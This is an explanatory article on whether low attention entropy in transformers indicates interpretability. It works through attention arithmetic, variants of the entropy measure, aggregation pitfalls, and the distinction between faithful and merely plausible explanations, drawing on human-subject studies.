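# Does low attention entropy show that a transformer is interpretable?

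## Attention weights and the claim that focused attention is interpretable

Attention entropy measures how concentrated a transformer's attention weights are. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, process text by repeatedly mixing information from different places in it. An attention weight is the share of a mixture, between 0 and 1, that comes from one place. Entropy is low when one or two places hold nearly all the weight and high when many places share it evenly. Some researchers read low entropy as a sign that a person can understand how the model arrived at its output. Some of them also say it is associated with better output, especially in machine translation.

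### How a transformer computes attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The English-German version had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard version, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. After that it works with positions, each holding a vector that started out as one token.

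The model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value vector. The query of one position and the key of another determine how well the two match. The value vector is the information that the second position supplies. To update a position, the model takes the dot product of its query with every key (multiply the entries pairwise, then add) and divides the results by a constant. It then applies the softmax function: raise the number *e* to the power of each score, and divide each result by the sum of them all. The outcome is an attention distribution, a set of positive weights that sum to 1. Finally the model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds them up. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues write this as

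$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where *Q*, *K* and *V* stack the queries, keys and value vectors, and *d_k* is the number of entries in each query or key.

In an example with invented numbers, the tokens are "rain", "stopped" and "play", and the query at "play" is (2, 1, 0, 1). The query has four entries, so the model divides each dot product by √4 = 2.

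| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | (2, 1, 3, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (1, 0) |
| stopped | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 1) |
| play | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.844 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 1) + 0.042 × (1, 1), or about (0.886, 0.156). This is close to the value vector of "rain", which has most of the weight. If the three scores were equal, each weight would be one third and the output would be the average of the value vectors, (0.667, 0.667). "Play" has a small weight even though its score is 0, because an exponential is never zero.

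Dividing by √*d_k* makes the distribution less focused. Without the division, the scores in the example would be 6, 2 and 0, and the weights would be 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. The tokens would rank in the same order, but the distribution would be much sharper. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products tend to grow with the dimension of the vectors, and they suspected that very large scores leave softmax with almost no gradient for training.

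An attention head is one such computation, with its own learned matrices. The standard version of the 2017 model runs eight heads in parallel in each attention step, with query, key and value vectors of 64 numbers each, then joins their outputs and multiplies them by one more matrix. Each head can produce only one average per position, so having several lets the model draw on different positions for different kinds of information. A layer consists of an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

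*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, explains that each step in a transformer adds its result to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. The vector in a late layer is the sum of the original token's vector and everything that earlier layers added. Attention heads mostly move information between positions, while feed-forward networks often transform it or retrieve facts. An attention weight therefore describes one transfer, in one head of one layer, within a long series of computations.

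### Self-attention, cross-attention and soft alignment

The 2017 model has a six-layer encoder that processes the source sentence and a six-layer decoder that produces the translation one token at a time. In self-attention, the queries, keys and value vectors all come from the same sequence, which is the source sentence in the encoder and the translation so far in the decoder. The decoder also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so that no token can depend on tokens after it. In cross-attention, the queries come from the translation so far, and the keys and value vectors come from the encoder's output, which is how the decoder gets information from the source sentence. Most current language models keep only the decoder's form of self-attention and have no cross-attention.

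With six layers of eight heads for each of the three uses of attention, the model has 144 heads. For a source sentence of twenty tokens and a translation of the same length, it computes 2,880 attention distributions. To report a single attention entropy for a transformer, a researcher has to select some of these distributions or average over them.

Cross-attention is older than the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added it to a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word. Earlier recurrent translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their translations got much worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau and colleagues kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. When trained on sentences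 of up to 50 words, the network scored 26.75 BLEU on English-to-French translation with attention and 17.82 without it. BLEU measures the overlap in word sequences between a translation and a human reference.

Bahdanau and colleagues also treated each attention weight as the probability that a given target word translates a given source word. The weights have the form of probabilities because they are positive and sum to 1. Statistical translation systems of the time relied on alignments, which explicitly linked a word in one language to the word it came from in the other. Bahdanau and colleagues called their version a soft alignment because several source words can share the link to a target word.

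The plots seemed to support this reading. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order, and it left the diagonal where French grammar requires a different order. When translating "European Economic Area", the model produced "zone" with its weight on "Area", two words ahead, then moved back through "Economic" and "European" to produce "économique européenne". The evidence was thin by later standards. The researchers plotted four sentences, three of them picked at random from medium-length sentences without unknown words, and compared the plots with their own sense of which words correspond.

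Two details of the 2014 paper complicate the idea that focus makes attention readable. First, the model translated "the man" as "l'homme". Choosing "l'" over "le", "la" or "les" requires knowing the next word, and the model placed weight on both "the" and "man". This more spread-out distribution makes sense to a French speaker, whereas a hard link from "the" to "l'" would have hidden part of the reason for the choice. Second, the vector at each source word carried information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the nearby words, so weight on that vector was not quite the same as weight on the word.

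Self-attention has no equally natural reading, because it relates the words of a sentence to each other rather than to a translation. Vaswani and colleagues still suggested, as a "side benefit", that it could make models more interpretable, and reported that many heads appeared to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences. Others later searched for such heads systematically. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces this history, including the heads that Clark and colleagues found in 2019: some connect a verb to its object ("baked" to "cake"), others a pronoun to the person it stands for ("her" to "lawyer"). Kadem and Zheng attribute much of the appeal of attention weights to their format. The weights form an explicit map from token to token, which resembles the way people read, while the internal states of a recurrent network provide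 no comparable map.

### The argument from low entropy to interpretability

A heat map of attention weights is easiest to read when only a few cells are bright. Entropy measures how concentrated the weights are, and several recent papers use it as a measure of interpretability. For example, *Multi-Agent Inverted Transformer for Flight Trajectory Prediction* (2025) presents MAIFormer, a transformer that predicts the paths of several aircraft at once. For each aircraft, the paper computes the entropy of the attention distribution over the aircraft in the scene and compares it with that of another model, AgentFormer. MAIFormer's entropy was lower and rose more slowly as traffic increased, from which the paper concludes that "the agent-level attention patterns are more concentrated and interpretable".

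The measurement supports "concentrated". Getting from there to "interpretable" takes further premises, which papers of this kind seldom spell out. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Low entropy means that few positions hold most of the attention weight.
2. The weight at a position measures how much the input token there matters to the output.
3. A person can understand a decision that rests on few tokens.
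4. Lower entropy goes with better alignment and better output, which proponents take as support for the rest.

The first three premises form a single argument. If low entropy means that the weight is on few positions, if weight means importance, and if people can follow a decision with few important inputs, then low entropy indicates a decision that people can follow. The correlation with quality is circumstantial evidence, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

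The oldest premise is that an attention weight measures importance. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that the weight reflects the importance of a source vector in generating the next word. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others. In physics, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) describes importance as the typical reading of attention scores but notes a prolonged debate over whether they reveal a model's reasoning. Kadem and Zheng observe that early work mostly took for granted that a token given much weight should matter to the model's decision.

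These statements differ in strength. Within a single head, a larger weight multiplies a value vector by a larger number, by definition. The physics paper's version, that the weight measures one token's importance to another, is a stronger claim because it is also about what the vectors contain. The argument from entropy depends on a still stronger claim, that the weight measures an input token's importance to the model's final output, after the computation in all the other heads and layers.

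Some papers link a focus on few tokens or inputs to ease of understanding. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine text with images or other data, lists normalized entropy (entropy divided by its maximum) as a measure of complexity. By this measure, an explanation is more complex when it spreads importance over many inputs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives an existing model extra training that removes as many attention links between tokens as possible while preserving performance, on the hypothesis that sparse attention makes the model easier to interpret. It illustrates this with a four-layer toy model that adds two-digit numbers. Both the ordinary and sparse versions get the sum right, but the sparse one uses a much simpler circuit, meaning the set of components and connections that carries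 out the task. This claim concerns the whole computation, whereas the entropy of a single attention distribution describes one step of it.

Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs*, goes furthest in tying low entropy to oversight. He divides the input into blocks by category, such as entities, relations or time expressions, and adds a training penalty that pushes each head to attend to only one block. He assumes that the keys of the correct block outscore all others by an average margin δ, and derives that the weight on wrong blocks shrinks in proportion to exp(−δ/τ), where τ is a "temperature" that divides the scores before the softmax. In his "localist mode", with δ = 2 and τ = 0.1, that factor is about two billionths, and entropy falls to a minimum set by the number of marker tokens in the block. In distributed mode, with δ = 0.1 and τ = 1, the factor is about 0.9, which barely limits the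 weight on wrong blocks. Diederich writes that localist mode would let experts and regulators audit a model for safety by inspecting its attention. *AILA* (2025), which reports first experiments with such models, counts attention entropy among its "interpretability metrics".

The mathematics here describes where the attention weight goes. Concluding that a regulator who sees the weight there has understood the decision requires a separate assumption, which rests on the premises about importance and understanding. One of Diederich's results also counts against using entropy to measure interpretability. If a designer makes *k* copies of each marker token, entropy rises by log *k*, but Diederich says interpretability *increases* because the weight stays on the correct block. In that case, the location of the weight matters more than its concentration.

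The link between peaked attention and quality comes mainly from work on translation. Mishra (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation*, calls peaked attention "arguably more interpretable" and reports that it tends to accompany closer word alignment and higher BLEU scores.

The first premise, that low entropy means a few positions hold most of the weight, can be checked by arithmetic. The premise that weight means importance has to be tested with experiments that change the weights or remove tokens. Whether attending to few tokens makes a model understandable depends on what one requires of an explanation.

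## Entropy as a measure of focus

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution. Attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so the same formula works for them. If one query distributes its attention over *n* positions with weights *a*₁ to *aₙ*, the attention entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\log a_j$$

Each position adds its weight times the negative logarithm of that weight to the entropy. A weight of 1 adds nothing because log 1 is 0, and a weight of 0 adds nothing by convention. Entropy is therefore 0 when one position holds all the weight, and it is highest, at log *n*, when each of the *n* positions holds 1/*n*. The examples below use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats. One bit, the unit for base-2 logarithms, is about 0.69 nats.

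If four positions have attention weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 nats, compared with log 4, or 1.39 nats, for four equal weights. The first position adds 0.97 × 0.030, or about 0.03 nats, and each of the others adds 0.01 × 4.61, or about 0.046. Most of the entropy therefore comes from the three positions that share 3% of the weight. This sensitivity to small weights becomes important in long texts.

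### The effective number of positions

An entropy of *H* nats is easier to picture as *e*^H, the effective number of positions. Equal weights on *k* positions have entropy log *k*, so *e*^H equals *k*. For any other distribution, *e*^H is the number of equally weighted positions that would have the same entropy. The peaked example has 1.18 effective positions and the equal one has 4. The distribution over "rain", "stopped" and "play" from the previous section has an entropy of 0.52 nats, or 1.69 effective positions.

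Without the division by √*d_k*, the same query and keys give an entropy of 0.10 nats, or 1.11 effective positions. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) use this effect deliberately in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, multiplying the scores of a trained model by a constant β before the softmax. Values above 1 lower the entropy, values below 1 raise it, and β = 0 makes all weights equal. Any positive β keeps the ranking of the positions the same, so a head can become much more "focused" while still giving the most weight to the same tokens.

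The entropy *H* also sets a lower bound on the largest weight. Entropy is a weighted average of the values −log *a_j*, and an average can't be smaller than its smallest term, which comes from the largest weight. So at least one position must have a weight of *e*^−H or more. If the entropy is below 0.69 nats, a single position has at least half the total weight.

Attention entropy describes the query, the position that gathers information, but papers are sometimes unclear about this. *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (Aizawa and Igaue, 2026) uses entropy to decide which image patches a vision transformer can drop to save computation. The abstract describes low-entropy patches as ones that "receive selective and concentrated attention", but the formula measures how each patch distributes its *own* attention over the others. A patch can have very low entropy while no other patch attends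 to it.

### Variants of the formula

The most common variant is normalized entropy, H / log *n*, where *n* is the number of positions the model can attend to. It runs from 0 to 1. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) needed it in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, which studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables. The model could attend to 4 positions on one dataset and 35 on the other, so the maximum raw entropy was about 2.6 times higher on the second.

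Normalizing puts entropies from inputs of different lengths on the same scale, but the same value can correspond to more positions in a longer input. For an input of *n* positions, a normalized entropy of *h* corresponds to *n^h* effective positions. One head in the table model scored 0.22 on both datasets, which corresponds to about 1.4 effective positions out of 4 on one and 2.2 out of 35 on the other. The gap widens with length, so a value of 0.5 corresponds to 2 effective positions out of 4 but 100 out of 10,000. A person trying to follow a decision presumably cares about the number of positions rather than the normalized value.

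*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses normalized entropy to sort the tokens that a language model generates during reinforcement learning, and checks the results with two other variants. Top-*k* entropy is the entropy of the *k* largest weights, rescaled to sum to 1, which excludes the long tail of tiny weights. Fixed-position entropy is computed the same way from the weights on the first 256 visible positions, so the number of positions no longer grows with the text. But it ignores everything after position 256, which in a long answer can include most of the model's reasoning.

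Rényi entropy keeps all the positions but changes how much the small weights count:

$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j^{\alpha}$$

As the order α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. It emphasizes the peaks at orders above 1 and the spread at orders below 1. Aizawa and Igaue tried orders 2, 5 and 10 to adjust how strongly a sharp peak favors keeping a patch.

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, chose order 2 for a different reason, to measure how much an attention distribution would shift if its scores changed slightly. The derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores form a matrix whose diagonal entries are *a_j*(1 − *a_j*). These entries sum to 1 minus the sum of the squared weights, which equals 1 − exp(−H₂). The result is 0.06 for the peaked example and 0.75 for four equal weights. When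 entropy is low, small changes in the scores barely move the weights. The researchers use this stability as a sign that a language model's answer is correct, not that a person can follow how the model reached it.

### Maximum weight, counts and distance

Rényi entropy has two simpler measures as limits: the negative logarithm of the largest weight as the order goes to infinity, and the logarithm of the number of nonzero weights as the order goes to 0. With softmax, the number of nonzero weights is always *n*, so it is uninformative for an ordinary transformer. Researchers therefore often count the positions needed to reach some share of the weight. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025), for instance, reports the number needed to cover 75%, along with Shannon entropy.

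These measures can disagree widely. The table compares the two four-position examples with a third, invented distribution in which one position has half the weight and 1,000 others share the rest equally.

| Measure | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | Four equal weights | One at 0.5, 1,000 at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy (nats) | 0.17 | 1.39 | 4.15 |
| Effective positions | 1.18 | 4 | 63 |
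| Normalized entropy | 0.12 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Rényi entropy, order 2 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Top-2 entropy | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Largest weight | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Positions needed for 75% | 1 | 3 | 501 |

The third distribution is by far the most diffuse by Shannon entropy but the most focused by top-2 entropy. Its Rényi entropy of order 2 is nearly the same as that of four equal weights. Which result is right depends on whether the thousand small weights matter, which none of these measures shows.

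Low entropy guarantees a large maximum weight, but the third column shows that entropy can also be high when one position holds half the weight. In practice, high entropy often does come with a small maximum weight. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) found high-entropy heads in BERT, an early language model, that typically put at most 10% of their weight on any single word. A head with no weight above 10% has an entropy of at least 2.3 nats, by the floor derived above.

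Attention distance, unlike entropy, measures how far away the attended positions are. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, compute it for images cut into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. They multiply each attention weight by the distance between the two patches, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, and add up the results. A head that puts all its weight on the neighboring patch and a head that puts it all on the opposite corner both have an entropy of 0, but their attention distances differ. Focused attention need not be local in text either. Li and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest normalized entropy sometimes drew on slightly more distant positions than the rest, because their attention was concentrated on a few relevant places in a long text.

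Attention entropy is also easy to confuse with the entropy of the model's output, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are. Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.19) between the two across 97,995 generated tokens. A model can put nearly all its probability on one token while spreading its attention over a hundred positions.

### Combining heads, tokens and layers

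Everything so far concerns a single distribution. The way a paper combines many of them into one number can change the answer.

Suppose four heads each put all their weight on a different one of four positions. Each head has an entropy of 0, so the average entropy is 0. But if a researcher averages the heads' weights before computing entropy, each position gets 0.25 and the entropy is log 4, the maximum for four positions, even though every head is completely focused.

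The discrepancy always goes in this direction because entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of an average is never below the average of the entropies. Gupta and colleagues warn that averaging attention matrices over many samples before taking the entropy also overestimates it. The difference between the two results measures how much the attention distributions vary across heads or samples.

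In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) added two training terms that push a vision transformer's heads toward different regions of a picture. They report normalized entropies for the last layer, which has 16 heads.

| Model | Average of the heads' entropies | Entropy of the averaged heads |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.884 | 0.927 |
| With the focusing terms | 0.749 | 0.917 |

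The left-hand column shows that individual heads became more focused after the training. The right-hand column hardly changes, so averaging the heads first would have hidden this effect. The heads were still far from attending to a single patch, since a normalized entropy of 0.75 corresponds to about 52 effective patches out of the 196 in each picture.

Li and colleagues average the heads of a layer before computing entropy. A low value therefore means that the heads are focused and attend to the same positions. A high value could come from either diffuse heads or sharply focused heads that attend to different positions.

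Zayed and colleagues also average the heads first, following an earlier paper, and then apply a second softmax. This flattens the distribution greatly, because the inputs to the second softmax all lie between 0 and 1. With four positions, even if the average puts all its weight on one of them, the resulting entropy is 1.27 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39. With 100 positions, it is 99.8% of the maximum. The procedure still shows whether entropy goes up or down, which is what they needed, but its values aren't comparable with anyone else's. They then sum over layers, so the total grows with the depth of the model.

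In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) try three other ways to summarize attention entropy. They compute the entropy of cross-attention for each word of a translation and average over the words, which gives one number per head. They then take the average or the minimum over all heads, or use the single head whose entropy best matches human ratings of the translations.

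- The average treats every head as equally relevant, although heads do different jobs.
- The minimum reports the most focused head, whatever it happens to be doing.
- The chosen head did better than both, but finding it requires translations that people have already rated, and another model would need a new search.

The minimum looks especially unreliable in newer models. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of each head in Llama and Qwen language models. Some heads stayed below 0.00001 nats throughout an input, so the minimum in such a model is practically zero for every text. Other heads fluctuated widely. The same head could also stay near zero on one input and fluctuate on another, so a head chosen on one set of texts may behave differently on the next.

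*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators* (2025) uses the mean and the maximum instead. For encoder-decoder models, it also pools the self-attention and cross-attention weights and rescales them to sum to 1. If a self-attention head and a cross-attention head each put all their weight on one position, the pooled distribution has two equal weights and an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though neither head is diffuse.

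Averaging entropy over layers also hides differences between them, and general claims about how entropy changes with depth are unreliable. *What Does BERT Look At?* found the broadest attention mainly in BERT's lower layers, whereas the review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) reports that attention tends to be more focused in early layers.

### Text length and causal masking

The maximum entropy grows with the number of positions, so longer texts tend to have higher raw entropy. Fomicheva and colleagues don't correct for this by dividing by the logarithm of the source length, so a sentence of 40 tokens can score higher than one of 10 just because there are more tokens to attend to.

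Causal masking, which hides later tokens from each position, makes the maximum entropy vary even within a single text. The tenth token can attend to 10 positions and the thousandth to 1,000, so their maximum entropies are 2.3 and 6.9 nats. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts for this by dividing the entropy at token *i* by log *i*. The division is undefined for the first token, which can attend only to itself and so has a maximum entropy of 0.

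Normalizing entropy corrects for its higher maximum when there are more positions, but not for dilution. Suppose one position scores 5 points above all the others, which score the same. Among 100 positions, the softmax gives it a weight of 0.60, and the normalized entropy is 0.55. Among 10,000 positions, the same 5-point lead gives it a weight of only 0.015, and the normalized entropy rises to 0.99, because each of the other 9,999 positions takes a small share of the weight.

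*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compares the same queries in shorter and longer versions of a passage to separate the effect of length from that of content. Every version ends with the same 8,000 or so tokens, the last 16 of which are the queries. Longer versions, up to about 64,000 tokens, only add earlier text. For each query and head, the paper takes the absolute change in entropy before averaging, so that increases in some heads don't cancel decreases in others. Few studies that use entropy as a sign of interpretability control for length this carefully.

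Excluding positions can affect entropy as much as adding them. Santiago Toledo and Martínez exclude the classification token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and rescale the remaining weights. Suppose a head puts 0.9 on such a token and 0.025 on each of four patches. With the token included, the entropy is 0.46 nats and the head looks focused. Without it, the four patches have equal weights and the entropy is at its maximum. Language models have a similar problem with attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of weight but contribute little information.

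### Which token holds the weight

Attention entropy depends only on the weights, not on which tokens receive them, so rearranging the weights among the positions leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model is judging whether a film review is positive, and one head attends to the six tokens of "The film was not good." (the full stop is a token). It puts 0.90 on "not" and 0.02 on each of the others, which gives an entropy of 0.49 nats. Swapping the weights of "not" and the full stop gives exactly the same entropy.

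A person would take the first heat map as a sign that the model detected the negation, but would conclude nothing in particular from the second. Normalized, top-*k* and Rényi entropy are also unchanged by the swap, as are the largest weight and the number of positions needed to reach 75% of the total attention weight. Attention distance would change, but only because the two tokens are in different positions, not because they differ in meaning.

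The first premise of the argument, that low entropy means few positions hold most of the weight, is therefore true of a single distribution, and the lower bound on the largest weight makes it precise. The premise can fail for an average over heads. If nine heads have an entropy of 0 and a tenth has 4 nats, the average is only 0.4 nats, yet the tenth head spreads its attention over about 55 effective positions. Even for a single head, low entropy doesn't show which token has the weight, what information the model takes from it or whether the result affects the output. In the first layer of the table model, Gupta and colleagues found two heads with the same normalized entropy of 0.22. Removing one changed the predictions more than removing any other head in the model did, while removing the other had almost no effect.

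## What it means for a model's decision to be interpretable

The word "interpretable" has no agreed technical meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that machine learning papers used it for several different properties, often without defining it, and argued that anyone who calls a model interpretable should give a specific definition. Lipton separates transparency, which means that a person understands how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a decision without necessarily showing how the model made it. People use attention weights for both. The weights are part of the model's computation, but people usually read a heat map of them as a quick picture of which words mattered.

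Papers that infer interpretability from low entropy rarely define the term. In this context, interpretability can refer to faithfulness, plausibility, predictability or mechanistic understanding, and an attention map can have one of these properties without the others.

### Four properties that go by one name

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents the model's reasoning, the judge may rely on it in a decision with legal consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

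They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and the useful question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, evaluates faithfulness and plausibility separately, along with utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal.

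*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, replaces the vague term "reasoning process" with two conditions that a researcher can test. First, the explanation's scores must predict, within a set tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input or the model's internal variables. Second, training must have prepared the model for that kind of alteration, because otherwise the result may only show how the model behaves on strange inputs.

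Predictability is how well a person can anticipate what the model will do on new inputs. Researchers often call it simulatability, following Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Lipton uses the same word much more strictly, to mean that a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies the strict definition, and limits the depth of its decision trees to satisfy it. No transformer of practical size could meet the strict definition, however low its attention entropy, so only the looser one is relevant here.

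An explanation can help users make better predictions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with its output.

Mechanistic understanding is the most demanding of the four. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes it as an account of how a model operates and reaches its conclusions, ideally for a whole class of problems rather than one decision. The account has to trace the model's behavior to the contributions of its parts. Madsen and colleagues claim less for their interpretable language model. Its output can be traced to input tokens, concepts and similar training texts, but they state that this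 is not a claim about every neuron or attention head.

### A classifier that relies on the reviewer's name

Suppose a transformer classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and each review begins with its author's name. For "Dana Reed: a wonderful film", the last attention head before the output puts 0.95 of its weight on "wonderful", and the model gives a 97% probability that the review is positive. But nearly all of Reed's reviews in the training data were positive, and the model has learned to rely on the name. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" lowers the probability only to 96%, while changing the name to that of a harsh critic lowers it to 8%.

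A transformer could easily work this way, because an earlier layer can copy information about the name into the vector at "wonderful", and the last head then retrieves it from there. The weight of 0.95 correctly describes that final transfer, but it doesn't measure how much the word "wonderful" mattered.

The map is highly plausible, since most people would have picked the same word. It is unfaithful by the test of Madsen and colleagues, because "wonderful" has the highest weight but changing it hardly affects the decision. Swapping one name for another is a fairer test than deleting the name, since the model was trained only on reviews that include one. The map also makes the model harder to predict, because a reader would wrongly expect "Dana Reed: a dreadful film" to come out negative. It also leaves out the step in the mechanism that explains the decision, in which information about the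 name moves to "wonderful".

Low entropy probably makes the problem worse in this case, because a map that highlights one word gives the reader little reason to look elsewhere. Lipton warns of a similar problem in people, citing reports that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. A map that put most of its weight on "Dana Reed" would look odd, but it would be closer to the truth and far more useful to someone checking the model for bias.

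Researchers can't establish faithfulness by asking people whether an attention map looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should exclude human judgment, because people who could judge it would already understand the model. Sun compared several types of highlighted explanation and found some tension between how faithful they were and how well they matched the passages that human annotators had marked.

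### The case for short explanations

Premise 3 of the argument from low entropy is that a person can understand a decision that rests on few tokens. This has some support, because people can only keep so much in mind. For the same reason, Lipton's strict simulatability favors small models and fits the common view that a linear model with few nonzero weights is easier to interpret than one with many. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied, but had much less effect on accuracy. A later version, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), reports that greater length added around 10 seconds and introducing new concepts added around 20.

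Those experiments used rule-like explanations, which show how the factors combine. A heat map only shows which words to look at, and highlighting too few can leave readers unable to predict the model's decision. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, built a classifier that selects a fixed share of a text and makes its decision from that selection. They showed crowd workers only the selected words from 100 film reviews and asked them to guess the sentiment. With 10% of the text, the workers matched the model's label 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen words. With longer selections they did better than with random words, and the gains began to level off at about 40% of the text. Earlier studies on the same reviews had mostly selected 10–30%.

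The study covers one dataset and one selection method, and it didn't use attention weights. Still, it suggests that the most focused explanation may not be the most understandable. Attention spread evenly over 40% of a 500-word review, with one token per word, would have 200 effective positions and a normalized entropy of 0.85. That would count as diffuse in most papers that use entropy to measure interpretability.

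### Negation and the way tokens combine

A short list of tokens also doesn't show what the model did with them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that reading a heat map as an explanation assumes that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. This assumption fails for negation, because the effect of "not" depends on the word it applies to.

Two invented classifiers label a text "positive" when its score is above 0. The first adds up a fixed score for each word: +2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and −3 for "not". The second keeps the first one's scores for "good" and "bad", but "not" has no score and instead reverses the sign of the next word's score.

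| Phrase | Classifier that adds | Classifier that reverses |
|---|---|---|
| good | +2 | +2 |
| bad | −2 | −2 |
| not good | −1 | −2 |
| not bad | −5 | +2 |

Both classifiers label "not good" as negative, and both depend on the two words. A heat map with half the weight on each word would be reasonably faithful to either classifier. But a reader who had only that map and the answer could not tell which classifier produced them, so they could not predict how it would label "not bad". The explanation is as short as it could be, but it leaves out how the words combine.

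Researchers can directly measure how a model combines words. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018), a study of recurrent networks, takes the score of a whole phrase and subtracts the scores of the negation word and of the part it negates. For "not bad", the difference is −5 + 3 + 2 = 0 for the classifier that adds word scores and 2 − 0 + 2 = +4 for the one that reverses the score of "bad". In the trained network, this measure clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting", which is evidence that the network had learned a negation mechanism.

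*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) shows that single-word scores can miss interactions between words in a transformer. BERT classified one review as positive although most of its words, taken individually, pushed toward negative. The paper's method traced the result to a strong positive interaction between "not" and "bad". *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) says that a sentiment model needs fixing if it shows no such interaction between "not" and the word it modifies.

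Attention has an advantage over a plain list of words because it links pairs of positions. If a head at "bad" puts 0.9 of its weight on "not", the reader learns that the model linked the two words. But the weight would be the same whether the information from "not" reversed "bad", strengthened it or did nothing, because the effect depends on the value vector and later computation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) similarly concludes that attention highlights can help people find the key inputs but do not explain the mechanism.

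### Whether attention maps help people

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) bears on premise 3. Akula and Zhu ask whether, if attention does match feature importance, showing it to people improves their trust in a model and their reliance on it. They randomly assigned 180 people with no background in computer vision or machine learning to nine groups. Everyone saw pictures of birds and a model's predictions. One group got no explanations, five got heat maps from different methods, and three got other kinds of explanation, such as the concepts that influenced the model or the changes to a picture that would have altered its answer.

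The participants then judged which pictures the model would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu scored trust as the share of the model's successes and the share of its failures that people predicted, and based reliance on the sum of the two. None of the heat-map groups differed significantly from the group without explanations. The groups that saw concepts or altered pictures did significantly better than the heat-map groups. On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 and the usefulness of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. Ratings of confidence, understandability and accuracy did not differ significantly.

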